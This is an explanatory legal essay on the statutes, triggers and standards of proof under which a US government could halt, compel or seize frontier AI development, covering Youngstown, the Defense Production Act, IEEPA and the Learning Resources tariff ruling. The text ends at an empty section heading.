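# Legal triggers and standards of evidence for emergency government intervention in frontier AI development

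## What the law asks before a government may stop private AI work

Emergency powers let officials act against private people and businesses faster, and with fewer safeguards, than ordinary law allows. Governments have used them to close premises in epidemics, direct factories in wartime and freeze foreign assets. Lawyers and officials now ask whether these powers also cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of private companies build. The question became practical in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models.

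Each power to stop private AI work has a trigger, a fact or condition that must exist before an official may use it. A government lawyer has to show that the available evidence fits the wording of the trigger, which the legislature often wrote decades ago with strikes or enemy states in mind. That question is narrower than how dangerous the technology is, which is the main subject of public debate about AI emergencies.

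Five questions take any emergency power apart:

1. Who decides? It may be a president, a minister, the head of an agency or a judge. Lawyers call the official's formal statement that the trigger exists a finding.
2. What fact must exist?
3. How sure must the decision-maker be? The answer is the standard of proof.
4. What may the decision-maker order? The order that matters most for AI is a stop order, which halts the training, internal use or release of a model.
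5. Who checks the decision, and when does it lapse? How closely a court later examines the finding is the standard of review. A court that gives weight to the official's judgement in place of its own practises deference.

The legal trigger for an order has to be assessed together with how long the order lasts and how it can be reviewed. A loose trigger is less worrying if the order expires after thirty days and a judge reviews it in the first week. Even a strict trigger gives a company very little protection if nobody may challenge the finding that it was met.

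### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading American case on who decides when the government may take control of private businesses is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (FindLaw, 2024). Justice Hugo Black described the events in the Supreme Court's majority opinion. In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union failed to agree on new contracts. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, which could not settle it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. Because nearly every weapon needs steel, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills a few hours before the deadline and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again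 twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge forbade the seizure on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure. The vote was six to three, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The workers then struck for 53 days.

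Black reasoned that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers called the seizure procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had considered a power to seize plants in labour emergencies and had voted it down. According to Teaching American History, the law it passed that year over Truman's veto instead let presidents order strikers back to work for eighty days, and Truman chose not to use it. Black also held that command of the armed forces did not allow the president to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

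In Youngstown, the government defended its seizure of the steel mills by relying on President Truman's finding that a stoppage in steel production would bring national catastrophe. Justice Black's majority opinion did not consider whether Truman was right. Even strong evidence of danger does not give an official a power the law withholds, so alarming data about an AI model would not, by themselves, entitle a president to shut it down.

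Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* but wrote a separate opinion, which presidents and judges still cite. He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised an act, the president's authority is at its maximum, and anyone challenging the act carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any the Constitution gives Congress over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had enacted three procedures for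 taking private property or protecting the economy, and Truman had used none of them. *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025), by Karen Sokol, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, treats the framework as a guide to how strictly courts review a president's act.

As attorney general, Jackson had defended a wartime seizure of industry by pointing to an "aggregate" of presidential powers, and Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* records that the dissenters relied heavily on that opinion. Jackson replied that a judge cannot accept an advocate's statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself". His better answer to the argument from necessity was that Congress can grant emergency powers in advance. In 1939 the attorney general had listed ninety-nine of them. A statute lets the public read how far a power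 goes and lets those it affects learn their rights. Jackson wrote that without a statute, perhaps not even the president knew the limits of the power he was claiming, and nobody could say what event would end it.

A president who stopped an AI training run without a statute would probably argue that the order fell in the zone of twilight, because Congress wrote none of its older emergency laws with such runs in mind. The company would answer, as the steel companies could, that Congress has legislated on exports, war production and economic emergencies, attached conditions each time, and the president bypassed those conditions. A US president therefore normally needs a statute, and the wording of particular statutes matters a great deal.

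### Halting, compelling and seizing

Truman seized the steel mills to keep them running. A stop order has the opposite aim, and the power to do one does not include the power to do the other. A government halts an activity when it orders a company to stop it. It compels a company when it orders it to do something, such as fill a government contract ahead of other customers' orders or hand over test results. It seizes a company when it takes possession and either runs the business itself or has the existing managers run it on government terms, as Sawyer did.

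Two disputes over the Defense Production Act show the difference between compelling production and restricting it. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers in an executive order, since rescinded, that made AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while the order was in force, calls that objection legally dubious. But it concedes that during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act's power to prioritize some contracts in the traditional way, to stimulate production and never to prevent it. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over safety guardrails. Lawfare judged that he probably had in mind the Act's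 core power of compulsion, which Congress designed for steel mills and tank factories. An official who wants to stop a company's work, rather than make it supply something as Hegseth did, needs a different argument and perhaps a different law.

### Where a state could step in

A government could intervene at four points, the earliest of which is the supply of computing power. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and customs officers can hold. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to China. But cutting supply works slowly, because the chips already in data centres keep running.

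The next stage is training, the long computation that produces the model. A government that halts training acts before the model can do any harm, but it will have little evidence because no one will have fully tested what the model can do.

After training a model, a developer can use it internally for months without selling it. The Institute for Law & AI groups American powers under hardware, creation and dissemination, with no separate heading for internal use. The omission matters because a law that applies only when a company offers a model to the public does not cover a model used only internally. Export law comes closer to covering internal use, because under US regulations, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

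Release is the most visible point for intervention. A company can switch off a model that customers reach over the internet, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and no order will recall the copies. US export rules generally do not cover published software.

The Institute for Law & AI gives the short answer "no" to the question of whether existing American powers could support a full system of tracking and licensing for AI hardware, creation and dissemination. That answer does not rule out a single emergency order, which is much narrower than a licensing system.

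### How sure is sure enough

A standard of proof divides the risk of a mistaken decision between the two sides. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained this in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a Supreme Court case about a man whom Texas wanted to confine indefinitely in a mental hospital. The parties to an ordinary suit over money share the risk about equally because society cares little which of them wins, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it.

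Reasonable suspicion is one of the least demanding legal standards of evidence. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked, assumed that the owner was driving and pulled him over. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, saying that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51 per cent accuracy. The standard still requires an objective basis for suspecting the particular person.

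The substantial evidence standard is slightly more demanding. It requires evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion, a threshold that the Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) describes as "not high". In that case, a government expert on the job market had refused to hand over the private surveys behind her figures. The Court held that such a refusal does not automatically disqualify an expert's testimony.

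The next standard up is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the Supreme Court called this the default in American civil litigation and listed the exceptions. A higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in the rare case where the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual. The highest standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which applies in criminal cases.

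A company facing a stop order would find little support in precedent for claiming that last exception. Apart from some First Amendment cases, the Supreme Court's constitutional and coercive-action examples involve individuals facing confinement or the loss of a child or citizenship. The severity of a sanction did not by itself raise the standard of proof in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981), where the Commission had barred an investment manager for life from working with investment advisers. He asked for clear and convincing proof, but the Court held that Congress had already chosen the preponderance standard for formal agency hearings of that kind, and that it was not for the Court to judge the wisdom of that choice. Emergency orders seldom follow such a hearing, and many emergency statutes name no standard of proof, requiring only that the official "find" or "determine"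 that the trigger exists.

All of this concerns the person who makes the decision. A court that reviews it later does a different job, and even agencies have muddled the two. The Federal Trade Commission once suspended a lawyer, Francis Charlton, for passing a confidential Commission document to his employer, a cereal maker under investigation. Charlton said he had not known what the document contained. The Commission decided against him on "substantial evidence", which it took to mean something less than the weight of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit's *Francis J. Charlton, Appellant, v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976) sent the case back. Substantial evidence, the judges held, is the test a court applies to an agency's findings, and the agency itself must first believe that the charge is more likely true than not. (The phrase is slippery: in *Steadman* the Court read it as a standard of proof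 in one section of the Administrative Procedure Act and as a standard of review in another.)

Suppose an official concludes that a model is probably dangerous. Under a deferential standard of review, a judge who reads the same file might put the chance at 40 per cent and still uphold the finding, because a reasonable person could have reached it. The official therefore mostly decides the matter, although courts look harder at orders that burden constitutional rights.

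### Trends, test results and incidents

A government might have three kinds of evidence about frontier AI: trends, test results and incidents. Trends are measurements over time, such as the length of tasks that models can finish unaided or the share of a laboratory's research that AI systems do. A trend-based warning is one inferred from the direction and speed of trends before any harm has occurred. Test results describe what one model did under set conditions, such as whether it broke into a defended computer network. Incidents are real-world events, such as a theft, an attack or a system escaping its operators' control.

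Trends provide the earliest evidence but prove the least about any particular company. If an AI statute borrowed the standard in *Glover*, a government would struggle to meet even its modest requirement of suspicion about someone in particular with a graph of the whole industry. A test result concerns a named model, but people can dispute whether the test resembled real conditions and whether the model's abilities would lead to harm. An incident is the easiest to prove, but it provides evidence only after harm has begun.

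Courts have faced the difficulty of proving future danger before. In *Addington*, the justices doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, since the answer depends on how experts interpret the facts. They chose a standard between the civil and criminal ones, going above the ordinary civil standard because a wrongful confinement could injure the patient far more than a wrongful release could harm the state. Officials who fear an AI catastrophe would say that wrongly allowing the work could do more harm than wrongly stopping it, which by the Court's reasoning would support requiring less proof from them. But that argument works only if they can first show that a catastrophe is a serious possibility, which is the point in dispute.

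Officials would have less time to gather evidence if AI progress became self-accelerating (also called recursive self-improvement), which means that it speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Harder research problems or a shortage of chips could cancel the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability of the best model doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks, and that an agency needs four and a half months to collect evidence, hear the company and draft an order. In the first year, the evidence would understate the model's capability by less than a third by the time the agency signed the order. If the agency began work at month eighteen, the model would be four times as capable as the evidence showed.

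## The Defense Production Act: compelling production and diverting computing power

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the obvious American statute for an official who expects to have little evidence until late, because it requires little. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry towards military needs. Its main powers can be used without declaring an emergency, holding a hearing or proving that a company has done anything dangerous. But their use must be connected to defence supply, so the Act is far more useful for making an AI company provide something than for making it stop development.

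### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Section 101 contains the Act's powers to compel companies. Under the best-known power, priority, a government agency places a "rated" order that the supplier must fill before its other contracts. Defence buyers do this regularly, including for software, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The president may also make a company accept a contract it does not want, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and how much. The government used allocation in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials have barely used it since.

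To use any of the three powers, the president must deem the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress set no standard of proof for this finding, and "appropriate" is weaker than "necessary". On the text alone, a president who sincerely thinks an order would help has met the requirement.

The president must meet a stricter test to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions on every use of Title I, the part of the Act that contains section 101, but the statute attaches them only to control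 of the civilian market. An order about one developer's data centre would therefore probably need just the basic finding, while an order rationing advanced chips across the country would need the stricter ones too. Even the stricter findings concern shortage, not how dangerous a model might be, so officials would support them with figures on supply and demand.

### How far "national defense" stretches

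The Act's definition of national defense includes "programs for military and energy production or construction," homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have relied on this breadth. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration invoked the Act for vaccines and medical supplies, and Biden later used it for clean energy. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas processing and storage were essential to national defense. That October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. The administration said the money would lower fuel prices, but experts were sceptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

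The energy measures came under Title III, which lets the government expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies but not command anyone. However, the same definition of national defense governs Titles I and III. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". If refinery output and petrol prices fall within it, so does a frontier model that the armed forces already buy. A company would therefore fail if it argued that AI has nothing to do with national defense, and would do better to dispute what the president may order.

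### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. The company's contract, which the Pentagon had agreed to, barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept that wording or face an order under the Act.

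Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, argued that the legality of such an order depended on what it demanded. If the Pentagon wanted only priority in buying the same product sold to everyone else, the Act plainly allowed it, and nobody disputed that.

A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions was harder to judge. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold an unrestricted version to nobody. Commerce Department regulations gave Anthropic some support, because a supplier may normally reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise, and the government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as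 he thinks appropriate. Rozenshtein thought this broad wording gave the government the slightly stronger argument.

The Pentagon might also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety behaviour, which looks much more like an order for a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can use the Act to force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker answers that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and did not. Courts might agree with him under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress before judges accept that an old statute grants a vast new power. Rozenshtein compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York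 refused. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, whereas the FBI relied on a general statute that fills gaps in court procedure. But the Pentagon would also have faced an unsettled First Amendment question about whether training a model is expression.

A company that wanted to fight such an order would probably obey it under protest, because wilful refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend it within days. As Rozenshtein pointed out, Hegseth did not need to win such a case if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. After the deadline, the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is hard to reconcile with the finding that an order under section 101 would have required, because the Pentagon would be calling Anthropic both a danger to its supply chain and so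 valuable that it must be forced to sell.

### From compelling to stopping

Rozenshtein's reasoning implies that an order is harder to defend the more it differs from a demand for priority access to an existing product. An order to stop training differs greatly from such a demand because it does not require a company to supply any product.

The government could still base an argument on the allocation power. The president may allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks appropriate, and the Act's definition of facilities is broad enough to include a data centre. Under Commerce Department regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to move its facilities from one purpose to another. There is also a precedent from October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered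 non-essential gold mines to close so that miners and machinery would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The Board acted under an earlier statute with very similar allocation wording. In 1958, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed the mine owners no compensation.

But the gold mines closed because others needed the resources they were using. Allocation means redirecting resources in this way, and the regulations allow it only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy. An official who wants to halt a training run because the model may be dangerous has no other use for the chips. The official would have to argue that the halt itself promotes national defense, perhaps because the definition includes protecting critical infrastructure and the model could attack it. The statute's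 wording does not rule this out, but it would be a new use of a 76-year-old supply law against one of the country's largest industries, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would probably reject it.

Evidence of self-accelerating progress would do little to help a president who wanted to use the Act to slow AI development. If he could show that the best model's capability was doubling every few months, that would be a strong reason under the Act for the armed forces to demand early access to the model. A president who read the evidence that way would order the developer to deliver sooner.

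### A worked example: first call on a data centre

Diverting computing power is the more realistic route. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips in its own data centre, with 60,000 training a new model and 40,000 serving customers, and the Pentagon wants 30,000 of the chips for military work.

Officials would have to find that the military work serves national defense and that giving it priority is necessary or appropriate, but they would not have to make any finding about the model in training.

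The developer's obligations depend on how the Pentagon words the order. If it asks for access to models the company already sells, the company must accept and serve the Pentagon first. If it asks for raw computing time, which a developer might not sell to anyone, the regulations let the company reject the order as one for "a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A cloud company that rents out chips cannot reject the order on that ground, so a developer that trains on rented chips could lose them if its cloud provider receives such an order. The wording of the priority power also leaves a gap, because it puts a defence contract ahead of "any other contract or order", and a company training its own model in its own building is not performing a contract for anybody. The government would reply that a supplier has to arrange its operations to deliver on time.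 It could also allocate the facility directly.

The order might not stop training. The developer could take all 30,000 chips from its customers, lose revenue, and keep training at full speed. Or it could take them from the training run, which would then have half its chips and need roughly twice as long for the remaining work. To stop the run, the order would have to name the 60,000 training chips. The government would then need military work to run on them and about $86 million a month to pay for them, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. If it left them idle, the developer would have good evidence that defence supply was a pretext. The developer would also keep its partly trained model, which it could finish later or on chips elsewhere.

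An order of this kind can therefore delay development, at the government's expense, for as long as the government has a real use for the chips. It does not stop the developer from continuing to use an already trained model internally on whatever capacity remains.

### Information, agreements and requisition

Section 705 lets the president demand and inspect reports and records when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president can also use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Neither use requires the president to find a threat or shortage first. President Biden relied on section 705 in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training activities, the results of red-team tests (in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and their handling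 of model weights.

Republicans called this overreach. The legal objection is that section 705 exists to support the Act's other powers, and Biden was not placing priority orders, allocating anything or financing production. On this view, the section allows occasional surveys of industrial capacity, but a standing duty to report safety tests is regulation that Congress never enacted. Defenders could reply that Congress made studying the industrial base a purpose in itself. The government cannot judge what AI companies could supply for defence, or whether their products are reliable, without knowing what they are building and how it performs in tests. The order also did not require anyone to get permission before training a model. Defenders seem to have the better reading for reports on training runs and computing power, but their case is weaker for the safety tests, which had more to do with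 public risk than with supply. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. In an emergency, the power matters mainly because such reports could supply the evidence needed for a stop order under another law.

A trend-based warning could most easily support the Act's finding on cooperation between companies. Section 708 lets companies make government-approved agreements with some protection from antitrust law. The president must first find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to the programmes that prepare for it, so a possible threat is enough. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump made this finding on 11 June 2026. Frontier developers might in principle use such an agreement to slow down together, but the government cannot make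 an unwilling company join.

Title II of the Act once let the president requisition equipment and materials, but its trigger was much stricter than anything in section 101. He had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had tried every other fair means of obtaining the property. Truman's lawyers thought the Act's seizure procedures were too slow for the steel mills in 1952. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, along with the powers over wages, prices and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act therefore does not authorise a president to take possession of a data centre today.

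### A statute on short renewals

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Two extensions carried them to 30 September 2026, and a third, in section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

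The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire within days. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Congress had still not settled the matter on 6 December, when KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) covered the deadline. A funding bill would renew the Act only if Congress again attached an extension.

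During a lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. They could arguably still place orders under rated contracts they had already awarded, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that four provisions do not expire, including those on voluntary agreements and reviews of foreign investment. Sections 101 and 705 are not among the four.

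A longer renewal would probably also change the trigger for using the DPA. The DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026, would extend the law to 2031. In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in March, it would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. It would confine the section 101 powers to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. An official who wanted a developer's chips would then normally have to persuade the president to declare a national emergency first.

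## Declared national emergencies and the economic powers they unlock

A president can declare a national emergency with a signature, but the declaration only activates powers that Congress has written into other laws, each with its own conditions. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko counts roughly 150 provisions that grant emergency authority, many of which depend on a declaration. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose conditions suit action against a foreign actor that steals AI models far better than action against the American company that built them.

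### From declaration to termination

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how the president declares a national emergency. The president must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Before anyone uses an emergency power, the president must also name the provisions of law he is relying on, either in the declaration or in a published order.

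President George W. Bush's emergency proclamation of 14 September 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, shows why it matters which laws a president names. Bush listed nine sections of the U.S. Code, all from the parts on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. He did not list the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the proclamation did not by itself let him freeze anyone's assets.

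An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president can end it sooner by proclamation. Both houses of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's will. Fifty-four declared emergencies remain active.

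The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency". It sets no standard of proof and does not require that harm has begun or that the danger is new. A president could therefore declare an emergency based only on a graph of accelerating AI progress. A company's lawyers would do better to challenge the use of the specific power the president invoked than the declaration itself.

### The tests in the economic powers Act

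Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977, and presidents have used it mainly for sanctions. The Institute for Law & AI reports that, when its memorandum appeared, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and had relied solely or mainly on the 1977 law in 65 of them.

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must have declared an emergency over that specific threat. The president may then investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but may not use these powers to restrict the import or export of "information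 or informational materials".

The president must consult Congress beforehand whenever possible and report to it immediately afterwards, explaining why he "believes" the circumstances amount to such a threat. The Act sets no standard of evidence for that belief. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison.

### When the developer's own model is the danger

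Suppose an American company is training a model in Texas, and early tests suggest that the model could break into the control systems of power grids. The president wants to halt the training run.

A president would have little trouble calling frontier AI development an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In 2025 President Trump applied those words to trade deficits that his own order described as "persistent". The Supreme Court later ruled against the tariffs he based on that finding, but did not decide whether the finding was sound.

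The requirement of a foreign source is much harder to meet, because an American company is building the model on American soil. Government lawyers could argue that foreign hackers would use it. President Biden set a precedent for that argument when he relied on an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks to direct the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would also have made the companies report foreign customers whose transactions could result in the training of a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. But Biden's measure concerned only foreign customers. The threat of foreign hackers is a poor reason to stop an American company from training a model, though it is a good reason to keep foreigners away from it.

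The lawyers could also argue that competition with foreign rivals makes the training dangerous. If that were enough, almost any domestic industry would qualify. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* makes this objection to a similar argument about tariffs, and lists technology policy among the fields that would come to count as foreign affairs.

The order would probably also fail the property requirement. The company owns the unfinished weights, and although it may have foreign shareholders, company law ordinarily treats the firm, not its shareholders, as the owner of its assets. The words "any interest" are broad enough for the government to argue that foreign shareholders have an interest in the weights, but a court that accepted this argument would bring most large American companies under the Act.

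The president has a better case for restricting foreign sales, because a foreign customer plainly has an interest in its own subscription. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that he could require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Such an order could cost a developer much revenue, but the developer could still train the model, use it internally and sell it to Americans.

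Even that order might run into the exemption for informational materials, which covers information in any format and lists films, CD-ROMs and news feeds as examples. A company could argue that a model's written answers are information and that a ban on foreign subscriptions restricts their export. Courts have read the exemption broadly before. In 2020, federal judges relied on it to block Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok under the Act. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, notes that Congress had to pass a separate law on TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld.

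It is unsettled whether weights count as informational materials. They might, since they are a file that people can copy and send like any other. But the Institute for Law & AI observes, in discussing free speech, that weights tell a computer what to do and that humans cannot read them. The government could avoid the question by first placing the weights under export control, because the exemption does not protect exports that are already subject to certain national-security controls.

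Evidence of self-accelerating progress would not fix these defects. If the acceleration were happening inside an American laboratory, the threat would look more serious but also more clearly domestic.

### When a foreign state is stealing the weights

If a foreign intelligence service has broken into the same company and is copying the weights, the threat comes from abroad, and the president may not need a new declaration. The emergency Biden used, declared in April 2015, already covers "malicious cyber-enabled activities" from outside the country. Two later sections of the U.S. Code chapter deal specifically with economic espionage in cyberspace and with sanctions for the theft of Americans' trade secrets.

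The president also needs different evidence. Officials have to trace the intrusion to a foreign government, which is familiar work for intelligence agencies, but they don't have to prove what the model can do.

The president could then freeze the assets of the hackers and any front companies, and forbid American cloud firms from renting chips to them. The exemption for informational materials would hardly matter, since bank accounts and rented chips are not information. But the stolen copy would probably be on servers abroad, where no American order could retrieve it.

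The Act easily supports an order against the thief but barely supports one against the victim. The president might want the company to stop training, or to take the weights offline until it had improved its security. Although the threat is foreign, the weights are the company's property, and a foreign state does not acquire an interest in them by wanting them. Once the thief had a copy, the government could argue that the thief had an interest in that copy, but it would be strange to use that argument to extend control over the original.

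### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

A president might try to avoid these limits by relying on the broadest verb in the Act, "regulate". Trump did so in 2025, when he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

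The six justices agreed that the text of the Act does not authorize tariffs. The Act uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do to imports and exports, and none of them refers to tariffs or duties. The government could not find any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The government's reading would also have let presidents tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. No earlier president had used the Act for tariffs in nearly half a century.

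Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Lim (2026) explains in *What Makes a Question “Major”?* that this requirement applies when the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A plausible reading of the statute is then not enough. In 2023, for example, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency did not allow the executive to cancel $430 billion of debt. Judges consider the cost of the proposed action, whether anyone has used the statute that way before, and whether Congress would plausibly have delegated such a decision.

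The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

The Act's text supports an order to halt AI work better than it supported Trump's tariffs. Its nine verbs include "prohibit" and "prevent", and the Court called tariffs different in kind from the Act's other powers. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of "regulate". But the six justices described the verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors "engaged in foreign commerce", and a company training a model in Texas is neither doing foreign business nor acting on a foreigner's behalf. Roberts was also suspicious of the tariffs because they were new and enormously expensive, and an order to halt AI work would be both.

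Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so the ruling should not be counted as six votes against any such order. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary, and Gorsuch pointed out that they had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases on the pandemic and climate change. The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. Justices in either group might be sympathetic to a president with alarming evidence about a model. The president would still have to explain what foreign interest the training run involved, because the statute requires it regardless of the doctrine.

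The doctrine may also carry less weight where a president has constitutional authority of his own. Del Terzo reads Gorsuch as asking what authority the president would have without the statute, and for peacetime tariffs the answer was none. A president acting against a foreign state's spies could cite his duties as commander in chief, but Youngstown suggests that he could not cite them to justify intervening in research inside an American company.

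Chachko thinks the doctrine is poorly suited to emergencies. Almost any response to a real emergency is economically and politically significant, and Congress writes emergency laws in general terms because it cannot foresee the event. She proposes that courts instead ask whether a more specific statute normally governs the subject and, if one does, presume that a president may not use a broad emergency law to escape its limits. Her test better targets the abuse that worries judges, but it would protect AI developers unevenly. Export statutes already govern sales of chips and software abroad, so a president would have to use those. No federal statute specifically governs the training of frontier models, so a company ordered to stop training could not rely on her presumption and would have to argue about foreign sources and foreign property.

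The Center for American Progress' *The White House* (2024) listed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the tools a president might use on AI, while saying that each proposal needed further vetting. The Act still seems a plausible tool against foreign customers and foreign thieves. It was optimistic, even before the tariff ruling, to expect the Act to support a stop order against an American developer.

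### Section 706 and the closing of networks

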